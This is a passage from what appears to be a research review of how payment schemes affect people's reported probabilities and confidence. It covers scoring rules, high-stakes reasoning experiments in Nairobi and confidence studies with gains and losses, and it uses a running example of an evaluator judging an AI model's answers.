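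Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums*, compared an unpaid question with five paid methods in a two-player game. Participants chose an action and stated how likely the other player was to act in a certain way. Paid beliefs predicted participants' own actions better than unpaid beliefs did, which is some of the best evidence that payment brings reports closer to the beliefs people act on. But paid beliefs were no better at predicting the other player's behavior, and the probabilities given for an event and its opposite were no more likely to add up to 100%. The five paid methods did not differ from one another.

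Hossain and Okui's experiments also support payment by the binarized rule, which produced more accurate reports of known probabilities than the quadratic rule did. Each of their participants used both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication: Belief Elicitation with Quadratic and Binarized Scoring Rules*, obtained the same results when each participant used only one. Hossain and Okui's finding is therefore better replicated than the Pittsburgh experiment's. The two findings are compatible, though, because one paid rule can produce more accurate reports than another even when both distort them. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review that draws on data from Hossain and Okui, Erkal and colleagues, and the reviewers' own work, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

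Most of this work used students in a laboratory, where an experimenter can explain the rules and answer questions. For *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) recruited 470 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. They randomly assigned each person to a flat fee, the matching-probability mechanism or the binarized rule. The last two offered a 40-cent prize. Participants first stated the chances of simple random events such as die rolls. Under the flat fee, 59.5% of answers were exactly right, compared with 53.6% under matching probabilities and 61.6% under the binarized rule. These differences were not statistically significant.

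Skill with probability affected accuracy far more than the payment rule did. Among people on the flat fee, those who had done poorly on an earlier test of basic probability were 43 percentage points less likely to give the right answer than otherwise similar people who had done well. Participants without a college degree seemed to benefit from the rules that paid for accuracy. Burdea and Woon's estimates imply that, among attentive people who were good with numbers but had no degree, the share of correct answers rose from about 78% under the flat fee to 84% under matching probabilities and 87% under the binarized rule. This finding is fragile because only two of the four estimates behind it remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

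Payment did more when people had to form their own beliefs. After a short true-or-false quiz on facts, including whether West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy, participants stated how likely each statement was to be true. Compared with the flat fee, the binarized rule reduced the share of answers at exactly 50% by 8.5 percentage points and raised the share on the correct side of 50% by 8.8 points. If people had only replaced 50% with a guess, about half of those changed answers would have landed on the correct side. The rule may therefore have prompted some thought, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out guessing. Burdea and Woon suggest that the quality of online reports depends less on preventing dishonesty than on whether people understand the task and make an effort.

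The paid methods did worse in a later study by two of the same researchers. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that people reporting known probabilities made larger errors under the binarized rule than when answering an unpaid question. Matching probabilities also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort. People with more skill in probability made smaller errors under matching probabilities, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research group that published the paper, people who found matching probabilities difficult often worked harder and became more accurate, which did not happen under the binarized rule.

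A complex elicitation method may help some people and harm others. Burfurd and Wilkening (2021), in *Cognitive heterogeneity and complex belief elicitation*, first identified which participants reasoned consistently about probability, then compared a paid method, matching probabilities, with an unpaid question on easy and hard problems. Under the paid method, errors differed less between easy and hard problems, which suggests that people thought harder when the problem required it. However, the gap between consistent and inconsistent reasoners was wider. An employer who used this method to compare evaluators would partly measure how well they handled the payment rule.

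Researchers disagree about which method is more complex. A 2021 review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha classes the binarized rule as "very complex" and matching probabilities as only "more complex". But Burdea and Woon's participants rated matching probabilities as harder to understand, and they answered 47% of comprehension questions correctly on the first try under that method, compared with 73% under the binarized rule. The quizzes differed, and Burdea and Woon had described the binarized rule without formulas, so the difficulty may depend as much on the explanation as on the rule.

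The online studies give little reason to expect a complicated payment scheme to elicit more truthful reports of known probabilities than simply asking. The case for payment is stronger when people must work out what they believe, or when their reports should match what they will do.

### How the answer options shift reports

Even a well-designed payment leaves reports sensitive to how the question divides the possibilities. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) used the binarized rule and followed the advice to withhold the payment figures. His 104 participants in Fribourg saw one ball drawn from a hidden urn and stated the chance that the urn was A. Half of the problems had two urns, A and B. In the other half, he split Urn B into two identical urns, B and C, which did not change the chance that the ball came from A. The average report for Urn A was 50% with two urns and about 46% with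 three.

Zihlmann explains this with a simple model. People who are unsure lean toward a default that treats all the options as equally likely, which is one half with two urns and one third with three:

Report = (1 − *α*) × belief + *α* × default

The weight *α* ranges from 0, for someone who ignores the default, to 1, for someone who always reports it. The default fell by about 17 points between the two versions and the average report fell by about 4.5, so Zihlmann estimates *α* at 0.26.

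The effect was larger when people judged themselves. Participants asked for their chances of ranking first or not first in a group of four gave first place 38% on average, while those who divided 100% among all four ranks gave it 22%. Since the true average is 25%, people look badly overconfident only in the first format. The reports moved by 16 points when the default moved by 25, which implies a weight of about 0.64. Zihlmann found smaller shifts when people estimated the chance that a sports team would win (46% and 38%) and, in a survey by the German central bank, the chance that annual inflation would be between −2% and 2% (9% and 6%).

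If an employer asks Ruth how likely her verdict is to be right or wrong, the default is 50%. With the laboratory weight of 0.26 on the default, she would report a belief of 90% as about 80%. If the form instead has four options, such as "right", "slightly wrong", "badly wrong" and "impossible to tell", the default for "right" falls to 25% and she would report the same belief as about 73%. The employer might conclude that the new form had nearly eliminated her overconfidence.

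Zihlmann proposes using such shifts to correct the reports. An experimenter gives two groups different sets of options, estimates *α* from the difference, and then solves the equation for belief. In the urn experiment, the corrected figure was at least as close to the right answer as the original report in about 80% of cases, but the average error fell significantly only when Zihlmann excluded reports that looked like simple mistakes. Because the correction applies the same average weight to everyone, it suits comparisons between groups better than judgments about individuals.

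The model also assumes that the extra option changes only what people report. Zihlmann's participants had to combine the starting odds with the color of the ball, so a third urn might have changed their reasoning and their beliefs. The first guess in the Pittsburgh experiment required no reasoning, so it would better show whether an extra option changes the report or the belief. Zihlmann still thinks suitable incentives are necessary to make people want to report truthfully, so he does not take his results as a case against payment.

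### Reporting a probability and working one out

When people are told a probability, researchers can measure whether they report it honestly, because they don't have to estimate it first. Evaluators find that estimate hard. Nobody can tell Ruth that a particular verdict has a 70% chance of being right, so she has to judge that from her own knowledge and from signs such as hesitation or a source she could not find.

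The later guesses in the Pittsburgh experiment were a small step in that direction. After the first report, participants saw balls drawn from the selected urn and had to update their estimate. When the draw did not reveal which urn had been selected, they gave the exact answer only 6.9% of the time. When the payment figures were on screen, 33% of these updated estimates were more than 15 points off, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other versions.

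Even in those experiments, participants had every number they needed, and they were uncertain about an urn rather than their own judgment. Ruth could report every stated chance perfectly and still be unable to spot her own errors.

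## Experiments that raise the pay for correct reasoning

People may fail to notice their errors because they aren't trying hard enough. If so, paying them much more for correct answers should make them think longer and get more answers right. Economists have often raised this objection to experiments on biased judgment, most of which pay little or nothing. Richard Thaler summarized it in 1986: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right."

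### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the objection with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover bonuses worth more than a month's income. They chose four well-known biases:

- **Base-rate neglect:** people ignore how common a condition is when they interpret evidence of it, such as a positive medical test.
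- **Anchoring:** an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it.
- **Errors on the Wason selection task:** people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, and often leave out a card that could prove it false.
- **Intuitive errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT):** people give the tempting but wrong answer to a short puzzle.

The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract and a more intuitive version, which made six tasks in all.

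Each student first answered two questions about one bias for a flat fee, then two questions about another bias for a possible bonus. Enke and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to a standard laboratory bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or one of 13,000 shillings ($130), slightly more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Adjusted for local prices, the two bonuses were worth about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States. The flat-fee questions always came first, so practice or fatigue could distort comparisons with them. The comparison between the two bonuses is therefore more reliable.

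The students spent about as long on each question with the standard bonus as with none. The high bonus made them spend 39% longer, or about 72 extra seconds per question, but it raised accuracy significantly only on the CRT.

| Task | Extra time with the high bonus | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the high bonus | Upper limit of the change (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points | +18 points |
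| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points | +4 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points | +18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points | +3 points |
| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points | +14 points |

The evidence that pay doesn't help is strongest for the abstract problems, where the data rule out all but small gains. On the intuitive versions, a gain as large as the one on the CRT is still possible.

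In the anchoring task, the last digit of a student's phone number determined whether the student saw a number around 20 or one around 80. The student then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. With the standard bonus, students who saw the higher number gave estimates about 30 higher on average. The high bonus did not reduce that gap.

Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to forecast the results. The forecasters saw how well people did without a bonus, and the most accurate forecaster won $100. On average, they expected accuracy to improve by about a quarter with the standard bonus and by another quarter with the high one. Fifty-six percent of their forecasts fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high. But they correctly predicted that the biases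 would persist even with the high bonus.

The students and the procedure are unlikely to explain the result. Two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact bonus, and the results were similar when the analysis included only answers for which students recalled it. Without a bonus, the students solved 34% of the CRT puzzles, close to the 36% in a review of almost 45,000 people, mostly in the United States or Europe.

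### Why longer thought may not reveal a mistake

In the abstract version of one base-rate problem, 1% of 40-year-old women who go for screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. A woman tests positive, and the student must say how likely she is to have cancer.

Of 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. The answer is therefore 8 out of the 103 women who test positive, or about 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure, and someone who ignores the base rate altogether says 80%.

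Suppose a student has written 80% and rereads the problem because a month's income depends on it. She sees 80% on the page next to the words "positive" and "cancer", and nothing she reads contradicts her answer. She also has no result to test it against. To see the mistake, she must realize that she needs the proportion of positive tests that come from women with cancer, not the proportion of women with cancer who test positive. If she doesn't know that these differ, rereading may only reassure her. She might also try a more elaborate calculation, such as subtracting 9.6 from 80, and get another wrong answer.

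The results fit this account. On the abstract problems, students were less likely to ignore the base rate completely with the high bonus than with the standard one, but their answers were no closer to the correct figure on average. Some of them had apparently stopped making the simplest mistake but had not found the right method.

The CRT is different because people can check their answers with arithmetic they already know. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. If the ball cost 10, the tempting answer, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120 instead of 110. Anyone who tries this check learns that the answer is wrong, and a large bonus is a good reason to try it. Enke and colleagues likewise suggest that people can disprove the tempting CRT answers without looking at the problem in a new way.

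Changing the wording helped far more than raising the pay. The intuitive version of the screening problem gave numbers of women instead of percentages and included a diagram. Across all levels of pay, students solved 26% of the intuitive base-rate problems and 11% of the abstract ones. The difference was even larger for the card problems. When the rule was that cards with an even number on one side are green on the other, 14% of students chose the right cards. 57% solved the logically identical problem of enforcing a minimum drinking age in a bar.

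Time spent on a question also predicted accuracy poorly. Among students with the same pay, an extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of being right. This correlation could understate the benefit of extra thought, because students may have spent longest on the questions they found hardest.

Alternatively, the high bonus may have made students anxious enough to cancel the benefit of their effort. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002), in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, describe a theory in which moderate arousal improves performance but higher arousal harms it. Anxiety may have played some part, but it doesn't explain why the students improved on the CRT.

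### Studies that found small gains

Yechiam and Zeif (2022), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled studies of 2,836 people that directly compared paid and unpaid groups on the CRT. Pay improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations. That is almost the same as the gain of 0.20 standard deviations in Nairobi, although the Nairobi gain took a hundredfold increase in the bonus. An earlier, broader review had found no effect of pay.

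In 2023 the same two researchers published a meta-analysis of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the standard example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Across 3,276 people, pay improved performance by 0.19 standard deviations. On average, 45% of unpaid people and 55% of paid people answered correctly. Most of the individual studies had found no significant effect, and economists and psychologists had long thought that pay made no difference to this error.

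The odds of a correct answer were 1.40 times as high with pay as without it. An increase of that size would raise a success rate of 45% to about 53%, but a rate of 10% only to about 13%. The effect looked smaller when the analysis used percentage-point differences, so studies with very low success rates may account for part of it. The gains did not increase with the size of the payment.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, measured people's knowledge separately from their motivation. The 1,706 participants recruited online first answered 12 easy questions that tested whether they could use six statistical rules. One question asked them to rank the chances that a woman's car has Bluetooth speakers, that it is green, and that it is both. It requires the same rule as the Linda problem, but without a description that makes the wrong answer tempting.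 At least a day later, the participants answered 12 harder problems, two for each rule. One group could earn 50 cents for a correct answer to a randomly chosen problem. Other groups were told to think slowly, to give their first answer, or simply to do their best.

People who just did their best got 58.9% of the problems right, and the bonus raised that by about 2 percentage points. Telling people to reflect raised it by 2.7 points, and telling them to answer quickly lowered it by 6.7. The gains from the bonus and from reflection were statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

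Knowing the right rule made a much larger difference. Among people who simply did their best, those who had missed both easy questions about a rule solved 26.5% of the matching hard problems, while those who had answered both correctly solved 68.5%. Knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who know one rule tend to be better at statistics in general. But knowing the specific rule still predicted success after controlling for numeracy, CRT scores and knowledge of the other rules.

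Lawson and colleagues found no sign that pay helped most when people knew the rule, as it should have if pay works by prompting people to use what they know. But their bonus was a weak test, because the people who could earn it spent about as long on the problems as those who couldn't.

### Which tasks respond to pay

Bonner and Sprinkle describe four ways pay can increase effort. People can choose to work on the rewarded task, keep at it for longer, concentrate harder, or spend time developing a better method. The first three can improve performance immediately. Developing a method tends to lower performance at first and improve it later, so a one-hour experiment gives people little chance to benefit from it. The students in Nairobi kept at the screening problem for longer, but they needed a new method.

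Reviews of pay and performance, which cover many tasks besides reasoning problems, disagree about how much pay helps. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, combined 116 studies of individual incentives and found an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, analyzed 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and found almost no effect. The average partial correlation between pay and performance was 0.046, where zero means no relationship, and it fell to about 0.02 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favor positive findings. By one of their estimates, statistically significant results were nearly three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. They note that earlier psychology reviews, including Garbers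 and Konradt's, made no such correction, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The reviews also differ on which tasks benefit:

- **Setting:** Cala and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.07 in laboratory experiments and about zero in the field. Garbers and Konradt found slightly larger gains in the field.
- **Complexity:** Garbers and Konradt found smaller gains on less complex tasks (0.19 standard deviations). Cala and colleagues found no difference between mental and manual work.
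- **Quality or quantity:** Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, found that incentives were better at predicting how much people produced, while enjoyment of the task was better at predicting how well they did it. The other two reviews found larger effects of pay when studies measured quality.

These categories are too broad to predict how pay will affect a particular judgment. Many of the studies that Cala and colleagues analyzed concern school grades or charitable acts such as giving blood. They did not record whether people could check their own answers, which seems to be the difference between the CRT and the abstract problems in Nairobi. Their finding that reward size makes no difference does agree with research on the conjunction fallacy.

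This suggests that a bonus would help an evaluator such as Ruth most with errors she already knows how to find, for example by adding up a column of figures in an AI model's answer.

### What accuracy reveals about calibration

All of these experiments rewarded correct answers, so they provide direct evidence about effort and ability but only indirect evidence about confidence. Higher accuracy can reduce overconfidence by itself, as in the example of Ruth reading more carefully for a bonus. Suppose the students in Nairobi were 90% sure of every CRT answer, whichever bonus they were offered. Their overconfidence would have been 52 percentage points with the standard bonus and 42 with the high one, only because they solved more puzzles with the high bonus. With the same confidence on the abstract base-rate problem, where accuracy did not improve, their overconfidence would have stayed at about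 80 points.

At the end, Enke and colleagues asked the students to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 7. The averages were 6.2 for the CRT and the card problems, 5.3 for the base-rate problems and 4.6 for the anchoring questions. These ratings are not probabilities, so they cannot be compared directly with the share of correct answers. But the students were most confident about the CRT and card problems, although they got most of the CRT and abstract card problems wrong. They were less sure about anchoring questions such as the one on light from the Sun, perhaps because people can easily tell when they don't know a fact.

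Confidence rose very little, if at all, with the size of the bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students may have partly realized that their extra effort was not helping, or may already have been so confident that they saw little to gain from working harder. The confidence ratings, which were unpaid, cannot show which explanation is right.

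## Experiments that pay people for accurate confidence

The students in Nairobi earned nothing for knowing which of their answers were wrong. A smaller group of experiments pays people directly for this knowledge, according to how accurate their stated confidence is. The prospect of a gain often makes people more confident without making them right more often. There is little evidence that such pay helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

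### Winning a euro or losing one

Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018), in *Two sides of the same coin*, tested whether a possible gain and a possible loss affect confidence differently. In the first experiment, 24 participants saw two striped patches for 150 milliseconds and chose the one with the stronger contrast. After they chose, the screen showed whether they could win €1, lose €1, or neither. They then rated their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Because the stake appeared after the choice, it could change their confidence but not the accuracy of their choices.

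The payment used the matching-probability mechanism, which compares a participant's stated confidence with a random draw, here between 50% and 100%, to determine whether their choice or a lottery decides the outcome. Winning meant receiving €1 on a gain trial and avoiding a €1 loss on a loss trial. Reporting confidence honestly gave participants the best chance of winning on both types of trial.

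Standard economics predicts that any stake makes people more careful, so overconfident people should become less confident whether they stand to win or lose. Wishful thinking should raise confidence in both cases. If confidence instead depends on how pleasant the prospect is, it should rise when people stand to win and fall when they stand to lose.

In the University of Amsterdam's *monetary incentives influence confidence judgements* (2018), people were about 4 percentage points more confident when they could win €1 than when they could lose €1, although they were right equally often. Compared with having no stake, a possible loss appeared to lower confidence by about 3 points and a possible gain to raise it by about 1, but the difference in size could be due to chance. People were slightly overconfident without a stake, so a possible loss improved their calibration and a possible gain worsened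 it.

Stakes improved resolution equally whether people stood to gain or lose. Meta-*d*′, the measure of resolution from signal detection theory, was 0.34 higher with a stake than without one. For comparison, someone with ideal metacognition who is right 70% of the time would have a meta-*d*′ of about 1.

The stakes improved resolution by making confidence depend more on what people had seen. As the difference in contrast grew, confidence in right choices rose more steeply and confidence in wrong choices fell more steeply. The prospect of a gain or a loss moved all the ratings up or down by about the same amount, however clear the difference was, which changes calibration but not resolution.

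People earned nothing by shifting their ratings in this way, but they also lost very little. Under this version of the mechanism, someone who overstates her confidence by 3 percentage points lowers her chance of winning by 0.03², or 0.0009. With €1 at stake, she loses less than a tenth of a cent on average.

To check whether the mechanism had confused people, Lebreton and colleagues gave 21 new participants two versions of the task. One paid for accurate confidence, as before, and the other paid only for correct choices. Confidence was about 5 points higher for gains than for losses when people were paid for accurate confidence, and about 4 points higher when they were paid for correct choices. Resolution improved only when they were paid for accurate confidence. This suggests that a bonus for each correct verdict could make Ruth more confident without making her better at spotting her errors.

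Two further experiments varied the size of the stake. One offered 35 people stakes of 10 cents and €1. Changing a 10-cent loss into a 10-cent gain raised their confidence by about 4 points, while increasing a possible gain from 10 cents to €1 raised it by about 1 point. The other offered 24 people stakes of up to €2, and again larger gains raised confidence and larger losses lowered it. The size of the stake had no detectable effect on resolution in either experiment. Neither experiment included trials without a stake, so the earlier improvement may depend on having a stake, however small.

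The same shift appears when people learn by trial and error which option pays best. They learn to avoid losses as well as they learn to seek gains, but they are slower and less confident when a loss is possible. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton and others, 2019) studied this first with unpaid confidence ratings and then with matching-probability payments. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* (Ting, Palminteri and colleagues, 2020) examined the pattern in six experiments.

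### Whether resolution really improves

Bröder and colleagues write that a later study with the same task did not replicate the improvement in resolution. That study, *Metacognition and the effect of incentive motivation in two compulsive disorders* (Hoven, de Boer and colleagues, 2022), tested 27 people with gambling disorder, 28 with obsessive–compulsive disorder and 55 with neither. A possible gain raised confidence by 1.3 points compared with having nothing at stake, and a possible loss lowered it by 1.8. Neither incentive affected resolution. They also did not reliably change overconfidence, perhaps because chance variation in accuracy hid a shift of only one or two points.

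Hoven, Brunner and colleagues gave nearly the same task to 32 people in a brain scanner (*Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, 2022). They too found a small shift in confidence and no change in resolution.

However, both studies awarded points for right choices, not for accurate confidence. Lebreton and colleagues had also found no improvement in resolution with that kind of incentive, so the brain-imaging team describes its result as a replication. The two studies are not fully independent, since 25 of the 55 people without a disorder had also taken part in the brain-imaging study.

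Whether paying people for accurate confidence improves resolution remains largely untested. The evidence that it does comes mainly from 45 people in Lebreton's two experiments and an earlier study by Hollard and others, which found a similar benefit from possible gains.

### Predicting one's own memory

Bröder and colleagues paid people to predict what they would remember. They recruited 128 participants for one experiment and 129 for another at the University of Mannheim. Each participant saw 60 German nouns for three seconds each and, after every noun, stated the chance of recalling it later, from 0 to 100%. After three minutes of puzzles, they had five minutes to type the words they could remember. About half the participants could also win or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction.

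Accurate predictions are harder to reward than accurate confidence in a past choice, because people can change the outcome they predict. A participant could memorize six words, predict 100% for those and 0% for the rest, and collect the full payment while revealing nothing about her memory. To prevent this, Bröder and colleagues also paid everyone for recall, with 5 cents for the first word, 6 for the second, and so on. A typical participant recalled more than 20 words, so one more word earned her at least 25 cents, while recalling a word she had predicted she would forget cost her at most 10.

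| | Experiment 1, predictions unpaid | Experiment 1, predictions paid | Experiment 2, predictions unpaid | Experiment 2, predictions paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 38.2% | 49.7% | 43.8% | 52.9% |
| Overconfidence | 0.5 points | 14 points | 1 point | 9 points |
| Resolution (gamma) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Average predictions were almost exactly right without pay but much too high with it. Paid participants predicted higher recall, but actual recall hardly differed between the groups. It was 36% in one group and 39% in the other in Experiment 1, and 43% and 44% in Experiment 2.

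Gamma measures resolution by comparing each word a person recalled with each word she forgot, ignoring pairs in which both words received the same prediction. A gamma of 0.35 means that the recalled word had the higher prediction in about 67% of the remaining pairs, and a gamma of 0.46 means about 73%. The improvement was statistically significant in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. The difference between the two results is small enough to be due to chance, so they are compatible with a small real improvement.

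Experiment 2 also varied font size. People expect to remember words in large type better, although size has little or no effect on memory. If participants gave large words higher predictions out of laziness, or because they thought the experimenter expected it, paying them for accuracy should have reduced the difference, but it did not do so significantly. Participants apparently believed that large words were easier to remember, and the payment gave them no evidence against that belief.

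Bröder and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Koriat and others (2004). People recalled far fewer words after a week than after ten minutes, but their predictions did not reflect the difference, even when they were paid for accuracy.

### What the linear rule can explain

Bröder and colleagues paid participants for their predictions using a linear rule, which does not make honest reporting the best strategy. They chose it for its simplicity, since participants already had to understand the payment for recall, and choosing between lotteries for each of 60 words would have taken too long. But the rule may have changed people's reports rather than their confidence.

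Let *p* be the believed chance of recalling a word and *r* the prediction, both between 0 and 1. The rule pays 5(2*r* − 1) cents for a recalled word and 5(1 − 2*r*) cents for a forgotten one, so

Expected pay = 5(2*p* − 1)(2*r* − 1)

A participant would expect to earn the most by predicting 100% for every word she thinks she will probably recall and 0% for every word she thinks she will probably forget. Recall was near 40%, and if she thought each of the 60 words had a 40% chance, she would expect to earn 60 cents by predicting 0% throughout but only 12 cents by predicting 40%. Maximizing her earnings would therefore lower her average prediction, but the actual averages rose.

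A weaker response to the rule would also have lowered the average. If people in Experiment 1 had moved every prediction to 1.5 times its distance from 50%, an average of 38.2% would have fallen to 32.3%. Payoff-maximizers could average near 50% only if they thought they would probably recall about half the words and were very doubtful about the others. For example, they might give each of 30 words a 60% chance of being recalled and each of the other 30 a 16% chance. Those beliefs average 38%, but people would report 100% for the first 30 words and 0% for the rest. This is possible but requires an unusual pattern of beliefs.

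Loss aversion offers a simpler explanation. Under this rule, a prediction of 50% neither wins nor loses anything. Suppose losing 5 cents feels twice as bad as winning 5 cents feels good. Predicting 100% is then worthwhile only when someone believes the chance is above two-thirds, and predicting 0% only when they believe it is below one-third. Between those limits, 50% is the best answer. Someone who gave every word a 38% chance would therefore report 50% throughout and appear to have become 12 points more confident. The paid groups' averages of 49.7% and 52.9% are close to the 50% expected under this explanation, and the second group's difference from 50% could be due to chance.

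The averages cannot show whether people became more optimistic or played safe, but the individual predictions in Bröder and colleagues' published data could. Predictions would cluster at 0% and 100% if people maximized their payoff, cluster at 50% if they were loss-averse, and be higher across the scale if they were optimistic. The payment rule could also have magnified a small increase in optimism, since a payoff-maximizer whose confidence in recalling a word rises from 48% to 52% should change her prediction from 0% to 100%.

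The rule may even account for some of the improvement in resolution. A perfectly calibrated person who predicts 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for equal numbers of words has a gamma of 0.63. If she then reports 0% for the two lower groups and 100% for the two higher ones, her gamma rises to 0.69, although she knows no more about her memory than before. Gamma rises because it ignores ties, and some pairs that were hard to tell apart are now tied.

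These problems do not affect Lebreton's experiments, because matching probabilities make honest reporting the best strategy even for someone who dislikes risk or losses. The shifts of 1 to 3 points in those experiments are therefore better evidence that incentives change confidence than the rises of 9 and 11 points in Mannheim, but the shifts are small compared with Ruth's 20 points of overconfidence.

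### Why a possible gain might raise confidence

One possible reason accuracy incentives fail is that they improve people's mood. Bröder and colleagues describe an experiment by Meloy and others (2006) in which people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a correct figure. Such ranges are usually too narrow. When Meloy and others paid for accuracy, people gave even narrower ranges, which contained far fewer of the correct figures. The payment also improved people's mood, which statistically accounted for the increase in overconfidence.

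Lebreton and colleagues favor a related idea, that people treat their feelings as information. Someone who feels good because she may win €1 would mistake part of that feeling for a sign that she was right. Other studies have linked joy to more overconfidence and worry to less. But Lebreton's stakes changed from trial to trial and appeared only a second before the rating. If feelings caused the shift, they must have been brief reactions to the stake rather than lasting moods.

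The team also suspected that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind the forehead, was involved, because its activity tracks both confidence and the value of rewards. The brain-imaging study only partly supported this. Activity there tracked confidence when people could gain something, but not when they could lose something or had nothing at stake.

Another explanation is that a possible gain makes people give extra weight to evidence for the option they chose. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, tested this explanation with 200 people who watched clouds of moving dots. Half chose the direction the dots were moving, and the other half watched a computer choose. Everyone then saw whether £1 was at stake as a gain or a loss and rated the chance that the choice was right. The researchers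 had told both groups to expect about 75% of the choices to be right.

Possible gains raised confidence relative to possible losses in both groups, but less when the computer had chosen. A general good mood does not readily explain why ownership of the choice should matter. Salem-Garcia and colleagues instead propose a simple model:

Evidence used for confidence = evidence seen + bias toward the choice

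In simulations by Salem-Garcia and colleagues, the bias was 1 with nothing at stake, 1.5 with a possible gain and 0.5 with a possible loss. This bias always favors the chosen option, so a possible gain raises confidence in right and wrong choices alike. The model alone predicted effects of similar size in both groups. The researchers therefore suggest that the stake draws attention to the chosen option, and more strongly when people have chosen it themselves.

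*Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports four experiments that support part of this account. Incentives distorted people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about outside events. But in the paper's model, people give extra weight to evidence for the answer they privately favor, while Salem-Garcia and colleagues found that the bias followed the computer's stated choice. If it matters whose decision is being judged, a bonus for judging Ruth's verdicts would affect a colleague less than it would affect Ruth.

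A reward for one particular answer can also distort confidence. The Psychonomic Society's *Do bounties make you more confident about how you perceive the world?* describes an experiment by Locke and others (2020), in which people judged whether a striped patch tilted to the right. A correct answer could earn more in one direction than in the other. The extra money was not evidence about the tilt, so it should not have affected confidence. Only one participant ignored it as an ideal observer would. The largest group of participants were more confident when they gave the better-paid answer.

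Finally, payment may turn a judgment into a bet. In an experiment by Yates, Lee and Bush (1997), students answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They also named the lowest price they would accept for a gamble that paid out if their answer was right. The American students' prices showed more overconfidence than their stated probabilities did. The Taiwanese students, who were even more overconfident overall, showed no such difference.

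Some people may like to bet on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* finds that the desire for control appears only as a desire to bet on doing well, and that people dislike betting on doing badly. In Mannheim, predicting above 50% meant betting on remembering a word and predicting below 50% meant betting on forgetting it, so this preference could have raised the average prediction. It cannot explain Lebreton's results, because someone who prefers to rely on her own choice should also overstate her confidence when facing a loss. It also cannot explain why confidence shifted when the rating earned nothing.

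The idea that people give extra weight to evidence for their own choice therefore fits the perception experiments best, though brief feelings may cause that extra weighting. Betting and loss aversion remain plausible explanations for the larger effect in Mannheim.

### Null and opposite results

Bridge players judge probabilities as part of the game. By the end of the auction, one player, the declarer, has committed to winning a certain number of rounds. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, asked 190 amateurs in Warsaw to write down the chance that the declarer would succeed, and collected 2,318 forecasts. In two tournaments, three randomly chosen players received a fixed 100 zlotys each (about €23). In two others, three randomly chosen players each received between 0 and 200 zlotys, depending on their average Brier score.

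The forecasts were poor. Declarers succeeded in about 40% of the deals that players thought hopeless or nearly hopeless, and in only about 75% of those that players thought certain or nearly certain. Paying players for accuracy made no significant difference.

This is a weak test of whether money improves calibration, however. A player whose forecasts were all 20 points off would have lost about 8 zlotys if she was one of the three players chosen. With about 40 players in each paid tournament, she had roughly a one in 13 chance of being chosen, so correcting the error was worth about 15 euro cents for the whole evening. The comparison also rests on only four tournaments, each with different cards. The results do show that regular practice at a familiar game had not made these players well calibrated.

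In *Overconfidence*, Amirkhanyan, Krawczyk and colleagues (2023) found that payment changed both how long students predicted they could hold a weight at arm's length and how long they actually held it. Each of the 347 students earned money for a charity for every second they held the weight, provided they won a draw. Half of them could earn more for the charity by predicting accurately. These students did not know the formula, but it rewarded honest forecasts. Each forecast selected one of six straight lines relating seconds to money, and the best choice was the line for the range in which the student expected to finish.

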